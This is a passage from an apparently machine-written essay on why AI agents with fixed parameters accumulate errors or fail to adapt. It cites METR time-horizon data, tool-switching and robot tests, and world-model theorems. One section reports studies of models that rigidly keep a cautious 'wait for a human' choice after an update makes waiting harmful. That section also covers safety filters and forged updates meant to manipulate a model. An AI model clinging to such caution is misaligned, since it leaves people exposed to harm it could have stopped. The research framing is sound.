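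The remedy is to train the program on situations that it reaches itself, with the expert supplying the right action in each. If errors can be repaired, the bound then falls to about Tε, which is 0.1 with the same numbers. In general, the bound is uTε, where u is the most that one error can add to the total loss over the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately. u is small if a good driver could get the car back into its lane within a step or two, but it can be close to T if the error has put the car in a ditch, which brings the bound back to about T²ε.

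This result supports premise 4, but it gives very little support to the claim in premise 5 that updates during use would help. The program with the bound of 0.1 also has fixed parameters while it drives, and it does better because its training included the situations that follow its own mistakes.

Current agents don't fit the assumptions behind the larger bound very well. Predicting human text in pretraining does resemble copying an expert, but the text also shows many people making mistakes and fixing them, for example on programming forums. Developers then use reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at tasks, so it trains on situations its own actions led to. A coding agent can also read an error message and undo its last edit, so an error needn't affect every later step. For many tasks only the final state counts, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't matter if the agent has fixed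 it by step 100. The larger bound remains a reasonable worry where actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, or where developers have no reliable way to reward success.

### A model's own mistakes in its context

Early agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

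*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies this difficulty with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model's context contains a dictionary that maps words to numbers. On each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Larger models did this correctly for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate.

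Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls during long tasks only because long contexts are harder to use. They wrote artificial histories of the task, varied the share of wrong answers in the model's earlier turns, and measured accuracy at the same late turn. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length had some effect. It fell further as the share of errors rose. They use the term self-conditioning to describe how a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

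If a model's error rate started at 1% per step and rose by one percentage point with each error in its context, it would make an average of 1.7 errors over 100 steps, instead of 1 at a constant rate. Over 300 steps, it would average about 19 errors instead of 3.

Self-conditioning is probably a harmful effect of in-context learning. A model that can infer the rule for "glim" from two examples can also infer from a page of wrong sums that the next sum should be wrong. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reasoned before answering mostly did not, even though their parameters were also fixed during the tests. Their accuracy at a late turn stayed about the same however many errors the history contained. They could also carry out far more steps of the task in a single turn. GPT-5 completed over 1,000, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432.

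Later work with robots also suggests that earlier turns can hurt a model's performance. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models supervise a simulated robot arm in a kitchen and deleted most of the earlier interaction from their context, keeping only the first 10 turns and the latest 12 or 6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some weaker models did better. The Anthropic team suggests that the old material had been confusing the weaker models. But the deletion removed harmless turns along with mistakes, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, as the artificial histories did. It does suggest that some models would do better with a harness that keeps less history. The harness still has to keep the first turns, because models that lost the first turn stopped following basic conventions and went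 in circles.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) applies the idea of independent errors to METR's measurements of real agents. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a given probability, where length is the time the task takes a human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how time horizons are measured. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the task's length. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. An agent attempts every task, normally six times, and METR checks suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task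 lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. These lengths indicate how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

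In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work that a human would need. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample with a half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well and took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task. He left open whether the model would hold for other sets of tasks.

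METR's first estimates for GPT-5 provide a test of Ord's model. They put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), so the 80% horizon was 0.18 times the 50% horizon. Given the 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, or equivalently an 88% success rate on 25-minute tasks.

GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate implies. For a task of about nine hours, four times the 50% horizon, a METR-style curve through the two measured horizons gives a 24% chance of success, while Ord's constant-rate model gives 6%.

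The exact ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons is not very reliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, raised the 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. The 80% horizon of 25 minutes comes from the earlier set, so dividing it by 214 would mix two sets of tasks. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, where a small change in success rate moves the horizon a long way.

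But the flat stretch is evidence against Ord's model. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a 30-minute task would be clearly harder than a 2-minute one, because it has 15 times as many minutes in which to fail.

METR's repeated runs are better evidence than the ratio. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were like a coin toss, six runs would all have the same result on only one task in 32, compared with about two in three for GPT-5.

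Most of the uncertainty about such a task is therefore about whether GPT-5 can do it, rather than whether a random slip will spoil a particular run. This makes retrying less useful. Three attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 88% if they were independent coin tosses, but only to about 63% under METR's pattern, assuming a 50% success rate in the mixed third.

A weaker version of Ord's idea could still be true, in which each task has its own constant failure rate. Mixing tasks with different rates produces a ratio below 0.32, because the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly ones with low failure rates. Errors may well accumulate this way in the mixed third. In the third that GPT-5 always failed, the cause could be a very high failure rate or a missing skill. A missing skill would make the agent fail at the step that needs it, however short the rest of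 the task was.

### From minutes to a working week

Time horizons have grown greatly over three and a half years. The first five rows below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
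| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because there were few long tasks. The revised set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

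*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, covers public models and abilities that bear on automating AI research. It uses the same basic method as before but adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

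This is in line with METR's earlier figures. In the revised set, the 50% horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

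The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. Most human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's human experts were stronger on harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

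Even so, an error of a factor of two is small next to the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, and that growth has large consequences for premise 4. If the week-long figure is a 50% horizon like the others, it corresponds in Ord's model to a failure rate of about 1.7% per hour of human work, compared with 18% for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. The model is too simple for the exact percentages to mean much, but the failure rate must have fallen by something like a factor of ten. Every model in this series had fixed parameters while it worked, so having fixed parameters can't determine how fast errors accumulate.

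This conclusion is limited because the improvement came with newly trained models, as on ARC-AGI-3, and because a 50% chance of success is too low for most purposes. METR reports that 80% horizons have followed a very similar trend, but it doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. By Ord's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. If its success rate falls with task length the way GPT-5's did, that would be closer to 10 minutes.

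### Work without clear or fast feedback

METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that software could check. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration on three measures, but these are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers.

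The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

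Models made some progress on the first task. METR rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently meet this bar without being good enough to use. METR included few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original ones.

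Missing feedback could hurt in two ways. During training, reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, so developers can easily give a model practice at recovering from its own coding errors but not from a badly chosen research question. During the task, an agent designing a test gets no error message when the design is fundamentally flawed, so it may build on the flaw for days. In terms of the opening arithmetic, the agent could make errors at the same rate as in coding but catch almost none of them.

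The November results don't establish that errors accumulated. The models also fell short at scoring arguments, which takes a single judgment rather than a long chain of steps, so they may simply have poorer judgment than people. The test designs are closer to a long task, but to show accumulation, METR would need to find designs that began well and went wrong along the way.

### Robots that plan without looking

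Anthropic's robot experiments come closer to isolating feedback, because the researchers could remove it. In one set of tasks, a language model steered a four-legged robot by sending speed and turning commands to a separate, already trained program that controlled the legs. The model usually received images from the robot's camera as the robot moved. In one task, it instead received an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all its commands before the robot started moving.

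Without practice, models generally struggled to plan a robot's route in advance and follow it without visual feedback. An early error can throw the robot off even if every later step is right. A robot that leaves a corner 5 degrees off course will be almost 90 centimeters to one side after 10 meters, perhaps already against the wall, and the rest of the plan doesn't correct for it. With a camera, the model could have noticed the error and turned back.

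Practice runs on the same hallway helped every model. Claude Mythos Preview did well after one, Opus models improved over several, and even smaller models eventually learned the route. Practice made no difference on a longer, harder course. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 (both of which have newer successors) completed it, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of commands and were not yet general planners. Weak planning may not be the whole explanation, because if small errors add up across segments, a longer course also leaves less room for error in each one.

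The newer models had a clear advantage when they could see results and try again. The researchers tested several generations of Claude on balancing a pendulum and on TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game they invented so that no model could have seen it in training. Average first attempts were similar across generations, with the old Opus 4 and 4.1 slightly ahead. Later models improved more on the following attempts by changing their approach after a failure. Mythos Preview was an exception on the pendulum, where many of its first attempts were already good.

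This is some evidence that better error recovery explains part of the growth in time horizons, although it comes from simple control problems and METR's tasks are mostly software. Recovery also doesn't seem to be one general skill. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on noticing that a turn was incomplete and correcting it, but its score on finding a way around invisible walls was 3%, down from 15%.

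Feedback also has to arrive in time. Keeping a legged robot upright by controlling its joints directly takes about 83 corrections a second. A language model could manage only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while the model computed each action.

Sometimes the models misread the feedback they had. None of them could steer a real robot dog around a loop of office corridors using only its camera. In some runs, the model misjudged the robot's position, placing it well inside a new corridor before it had made the turn, and based every later command on that error. In the simulated tasks, the most reliable remedy was to include a compass reading of the robot's heading, in degrees, in the context. This raised the scores of every model the researchers tried it with.

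## When conditions change in the middle of a task

An agent can also fail without making a mistake, because a plan that was right when the agent made it can become wrong if the world changes while the agent works. A travel-booking agent may find halfway through a task that an airline's system has stopped accepting orders, much as a driverless car may find its planned road closed.

To adapt, an agent has to notice the change, identify its cause, drop the old plan and find a new one. The booking agent has to see that its order didn't go through, work out whether it mistyped something or the airline's system is down, stop resending the order and look for another airline. The fix depends on which step fails. More frequent checks might help an agent that overlooks changes, but not one that notices them and continues with its old plan.

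### Telling a change from bad luck

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests models in a small grid game whose conditions keep changing. The player must collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how often moves fail and how much energy actions use. Every 50 steps, the player can jump to another part of the grid, and every 100 steps, its movement and sensing can get worse. Hazards spread throughout the game. Each model played 50 games on each grid size.

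| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These are low scores for a simple game, but the changes may not be the main reason. Excluding Qwen3, the models' average winning game lasted between 23 and 85 steps, so many wins came before the first jump and few can have involved the decline at step 100. The partial view and the false readings, by contrast, were there from the start. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested some of the difficulties separately, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped every 10 steps, perhaps because the jumps helped it explore. But they ran only five games per setting, so a single game changes the result by 20 points.

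The game did part of the noticing for the agents. The instructions warned that the environment could change, and a log recorded events such as an environment shift. The agents still had to work out what had changed, which is difficult when actions sometimes fail anyway. Suppose moves fail 5% of the time in good weather and 20% in bad weather, and the agent starts out thinking that bad weather has a 10% chance. Two failures in ten moves multiply the odds of bad weather by

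(0.20 / 0.05)² × (0.80 / 0.95)⁸ ≈ 4

This raises the chance to only about 31%, so an agent that changed its plan now would usually be wrong. Four failures in twenty moves would raise it to about 65%. So the agent needs a fairly long record, but the harness supplied only recent events and a short list of earlier actions. Similar restrictions held back GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and newer parameters would not have restored the missing record.

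### Tools that stop working without notice

In a card-sorting test that psychologists have used since the 1940s, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. The main test gives an agent three groups of five tools for scheduling meetings. All 15 do the same job and differ only in name and description, but only one group works at a time. A call to any other group returns only a notice that it failed.

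Tool group A works for the first 15 turns, then stops working, and group B starts. At turn 40, the test saves the session and continues it in three ways: B keeps working, A starts working again, or group C works for the first time. Because all three continuations start from the same history, the first serves as a control for the other two. The table gives the share of turns after turn 40 on which the agent completed the task, averaged over 16 runs. A turn counted as completed if the agent called at least one working tool, along with any supporting tools the task needed, and took no forbidden action.

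| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when the working group was one it had not seen succeed before. The models had the information they needed, because each failed call returned a notice and the whole history stayed in the context. When C became the working group, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still called no working tool on 57% of turns. In 66% of the periods after a change, it and MiMo-V2.5, a model from Xiaomi, called exactly the same groups on every turn. When those groups did not include the working one, the models had neither dropped the old plan nor looked for a new one.

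GPT-5.5 usually found the working tools but went on calling the broken ones as well. After C took over, it called all three groups on about half of its turns. This gave it a very low score on Ye's measure of accuracy,

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

where s_k is the share of calls that go to the working group after change k. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of three changes scores only 0.125. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14, even though it completed most of its tasks. Ye notes that calling several tools protects against faults, at the price of extra calls and delay, so a low Φ doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed.

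Ye then added a short instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's average from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The parameters were the same with and without the instruction, so they hadn't prevented these two models from switching. MiMo-V2.5 improved only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini from 0.25 to 0.32. Ye suggests that such models may need different training, which a developer could do before release.

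The tools' descriptions also mattered. In a similar test with five groups of cloud storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when they were described as parts of one service, but an average of only 1.15 when they were described as rival providers. Gemini also called fewer groups, down from 3.5 to 1.2, but mostly settled on one that didn't work.

Even an agent that drops its old plan may not find another. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) blocks some of an agent's tools but always leaves at least one way to finish the task. GPT-5.4 often gave up, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B tended to commit to wrong values. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching without making progress, which accounted for 85.1% of its failures with blocked tools and 90.8% in the default setting. Blocking mostly changed how often each model failed rather than the way it failed, so some of what looks like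 poor adaptation is probably poor planning.

### Changes before and during a robot's run

With robots, researchers can make the same kind of change before a run or partway through it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tested 17 robot-control models on eight simulated tasks, mostly picking something up and putting it somewhere. It used 22 kinds of change before the robot started and 20 while it was moving, including moved objects, blocked paths, camera faults and delays.

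Without any change, the models succeeded between 63.8% and 98.5% of the time. Changes during the run lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Changes before the run lowered it by about 32 points and had the larger effect on 16 of the 17 models, so having to adapt partway through was not the models' main weakness. But the two sets contained different changes, and part of the gap comes from a single change before the run, to how the robot executed commands, which left 15 models with success rates of 5% or below.

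Results are more mixed when closely matched changes are compared. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the researchers moved the object's destination before the run, but only 29.2% when they moved it during the run. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the change came before the run and 60.8% when it came during the run. Moving the destination mid-run leaves the robot heading for the wrong place, while a mid-run camera shift spoils only the later images.

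To test whether the models used what they saw after a change, the researchers froze the camera image at the last frame before the change. When the target object moved, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones. In undisturbed runs, live images raised its success rate by about 51 percentage points. Live images also helped four other models less after a change than in undisturbed runs, on average. This comparison exaggerates the problem when success is already close to zero, because live images then can't add much to the success rate. Looking more often didn't reliably help. In five kinds of change that called for a new plan, average success was 21.6% when the robots carried out a whole batch of planned actions before looking again, 24.1% when they looked after half a batch, and 19.2% when they looked after an eighth.

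The researchers also tried interrupting the robots after a change. In one version, they paused the robot and then let it continue. In another, they made it replay the actions from an undisturbed run, which is close to what it would do if it kept following its old plan.

| Model | No change | Carries on after a change | Pauses first | Replays the old actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% |
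| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.8% | 92.7% | 49.7% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 61.6% | 89.7% | 44.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 70.1% | 94.4% | 49.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 72.2% | 98.2% | 49.2% |

Replaying the old actions did much worse than carrying on, so the robots were adapting to some extent. For four of the five models, a pause restored success almost to normal, perhaps because many of the disturbances were temporary. A harness could add a pause without changing the model's parameters, but it would first have to detect the disturbance. In these tests, the researchers knew when the disturbance happened because they had caused it.

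Extra training before use also helped. The researchers trained π0.5 further on eight tasks, using ten demonstrations of each that included such changes. On other tasks, with its parameters fixed again, its average success rate under five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Over two thirds of that gain came from blocked paths, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With camera changes, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Developers can evidently train a model in advance to handle some changes, though improving at one kind doesn't necessarily help with another.

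### When a safe habit becomes harmful

An agent may notice a change, understand what it means and still do what it would have done before. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, call this "brittle safety" when the change has made a previously safe action harmful. In one of their scenarios, an unknown process is writing heavily to a company's file server when a routine backup is due. The cautious choice is to log the activity and wait for a person. Then a monitor reports that the process has scrambled over 4,000 files in 90 seconds, which makes waiting dangerous.

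Their main test used 351 multiple-choice dilemmas in two versions, one of them with an added update that changed which answer was right. They took the dilemmas that a model answered correctly without the update and measured how often it kept the same answer with it:

B = P(keeps the old answer | old answer was correct without the update)

Across 12 models, the old answer was kept on an average of 32.4% of safety dilemmas and 15.1% of commonsense questions altered in the same way, a gap of 17.4 points before rounding. Every model had a higher rate on safety, but the size of the gap varied widely. Qwen3-32B kept the old answer on 16.2% of safety dilemmas and 15.4% of commonsense questions, compared with 43.8% and 15.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 77.6% and 21.8% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the average gap comes from differences between the tests. When Choi and Kwon compared 73 pairs of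 questions with the same format and similar length, on four models, the gap was 11.9 points.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of these failures. Choi and Kwon took cases where three of the models had kept to the old action and asked them what it would now lead to. The models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of 320 cases. In 76% of the written explanations the researchers analyzed, the model ruled out a type of action whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 doubted the update itself unusually often, treating it as fabricated or manipulative in 14 of 21 explanations.

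That suspicion isn't obviously a fault, because someone who wanted a model to shut down a hospital's server could write a very similar update. The models also responded to how reliable the update seemed. In seven of them, B averaged 25.0%, but it rose to 44.4% when the instructions described the update as unverified. It fell to 22.5% when they described it as verified, and to 19.9% when the instructions were to work out the best option again from the current facts. Choi and Kwon also found that models rarely kept to the old action when the update came as a sensor or monitor reading.

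The update arrived in the same prompt as the dilemma, so these models had no earlier plan to keep or abandon. They were following a habit of waiting for a person that they had learned in training, which makes this better evidence that the parameters are at fault than the broken tools were. But changing the parameters during use would be an awkward remedy, because waiting is still usually right, and a model that unlearned the habit during one attack might kill a harmless backup job the next day. A model needs instead to give more weight to the facts in its context.

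The same goes for the safety filters around a model. Choi and Kwon tested several filters on 24 scenarios in which a cautious-looking action had become harmful. Three filters that were given only the proposed action caught none. A filter that was also given the current situation caught all 24. This filter ran on Llama 3.3 70B. When that model had to choose the action itself, it had kept to the old answer on 38% of the main test's safety dilemmas.

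### A taxi model that lost its place

A model might also adapt badly because it never learned how its surroundings fit together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using small language models trained only on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as north or southeast. The models never received a map of the 4,580 intersections. One group of routes followed shortest paths, and another wandered at random.

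The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest possible route on 97% of trips it hadn't seen before. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, much as a closed road might force a detour, and checked whether the rest of the route was still drivable.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
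| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path routes averaged about 40 turns. If the chance of a detour is 1% per turn, a trip of that length has roughly a 67% chance of having none. The model's 69% success rate is so close to this that a single detour must have been enough to make most trips fail. Like the driving program trained only on well-centered cars, the model had no training examples that were off the best route.

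Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over one another. They concluded that the models' internal maps were incoherent and that this made the models fragile. For two years, their finding was a standard example of a model that performs well without understanding its world.

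The conclusion now looks half right. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the models' internal activity and found that the model trained on random routes has a very accurate map. From that model's activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and predict which intersection a turn would lead to in 89.2% of cases. When they altered the activity to represent a different intersection, the model's next turn usually suited the new location, so the model was using the map.

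This model's errors came from losing track of the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can override it. The model then picks a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the taxi's real location. This happened mostly when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still far from its destination. Only 0.1% of the training data looked like that, but repeated detours produce this situation. Every detour was in the model's input, and the model could plan around it, but it sometimes got the taxi's position wrong afterward.

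In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the hardest detour test, the model reached its destination 63.1% of the time. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every turn raised this to 71.9%. That removed only about a quarter of the failures, so the model losing its place at this point in the network can't explain them all.

The original explanation still fits the model trained on shortest paths. From that model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the current intersection with the same accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections. The figure was 17.1% for a much larger model trained on slightly varied shortest paths, while a model of the same size trained on random routes had the accurate map, so the choice of training routes seems to have mattered most. All of these models had fixed parameters during the detours, including the one that still produced a valid route 97% of the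 time when half of its turns were random.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned at least an approximate causal model. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and so what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but someone with a causal model would also know that pushing the needle down won't make it rain.

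The agent makes a decision d after receiving observations o and a description σ of the change. Its policy π(d | o, σ) gives the probability of each decision given both. Its regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy. If its regret is at most δ for every change in a large class, then we can reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its success from its decisions. The errors in that model shrink to zero as δ does, and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

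The proof uses the point at which the agent switches its prediction. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a parcel will arrive on time, and 80% normally do. Someone holds back a share q of the parcels at random and tells the agent what q is. The chance that a parcel is on time becomes 0.8(1 − q), which drops below 50% when q passes 37.5%. A perfect agent switches from "on time" to "late" at exactly that point. An outsider who sees it switch at 37.5% can calculate that it expected 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 80% of parcels to be on time, without looking inside it. Repeating this with the motorway closed would reveal how much the agent expects a closure to delay parcels. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the outsider gets an approximate answer.

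The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including mixtures of changes. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without learning anything about it. The result holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model, which is why a model can be robust to typos or rain without having learned much about either.

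The most restrictive assumption for this subject is that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. This holds for predicting when a parcel will arrive, but not for driving a taxi or calling tools. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved a related result for agents that pursue goals over several steps and can see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended it to agents that see only part of the environment or act partly at random. Long-range goals are important here because an agent that only has to get the next step right may not need an accurate model, as *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out. For example, the taxi model trained on shortest paths could almost always make a legal next turn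 without a good map.

None of these results requires the parameters to change during use. Richens and Everitt study agents that adapt without retraining, using only what they already know and the description σ. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to find good decisions after a change. So a model with fixed parameters can in principle be robust to every change the theorem covers, if training has given it such a causal model. The theorem doesn't show how to train such a model, or whether today's data contain enough information to do it.

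The agent in the theorem also receives a description of the change, whereas the agents with the broken tools had to work it out. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that get no such description. Suppose two situations look identical at some moment but call for different actions, as when a scheduling request arrives and either group A or group B might be working. If an agent does nearly as well as possible in both situations, its memory must differ between them.

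Yamin and colleagues also calculate how different the memories have to be. Suppose the agent always reaches this moment, the wrong action loses at least 10 points, and the agent's average result in each situation is within 1 point of the best possible. If later rewards aren't discounted, the agent can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time in each situation, so the two distributions of memory contents must be at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For a language model in a harness, that memory can be the context, and the rule for acting on it can stay fixed.

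This result covers hidden conditions that stay the same for a whole episode. If they change partway through, much of the agent's memory is evidence for the old conditions. By turn 40 of Ye's test, the history held up to 25 turns in which group B had worked, and the agent had to give a few new failures more weight than those successes.

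## Evidence from systems in use

Ye could measure how much a change of tools reduced an agent's performance because the same session also ran without the change. Taxi companies, hospitals and offices seldom have such a comparison. They learn that a system has failed, sometimes from a stranger's video, and then have to work out the cause.

### What a field case has to show

A failure in the field supports the case against fixed parameters only if it passes four tests:

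- Conditions changed between the time the system worked and the time it failed.
- Performance fell, measured as a rate and not as a number of incidents.
- The parameters stayed the same throughout.
- Nothing else explains the fall, such as a new harness, a missing document or a different mix of work.

The failure rate matters because fleets and customer bases grow. A taxi company that halves its failures per mile but triples its mileage will have 50% more failures in total.

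Claude Code's problems in the spring of 2026 came from the product, not the model's weights, which is a good reason to rule out other causes before blaming fixed parameters. The trading agents that did much worse after their model's cutoff raise a different doubt, because they may have had little skill even before it.

A company with two models could separate these possibilities. Let a(m, t) be the success rate of model m on work from time t. The old model's fall includes any general increase in difficulty, so the company subtracts the fall of a second model that has the same design but more recent training data:

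age effect = [a(old, then) − a(old, now)] − [a(new, then) − a(new, now)]

Suppose the old model's success rate falls from 80% to 68% and the newer one's falls from 82% to 78%. Harder work then accounts for about 4 points of the old model's 12-point drop, and the age of its parameters accounts for the other 8. If the company gives the old model the current manuals and its success rate rises to 76%, the manuals have made up those 8 points without any change to the parameters. The cases that follow lack this comparison, though some of the medical studies come close.

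### Driverless cars at a closed road

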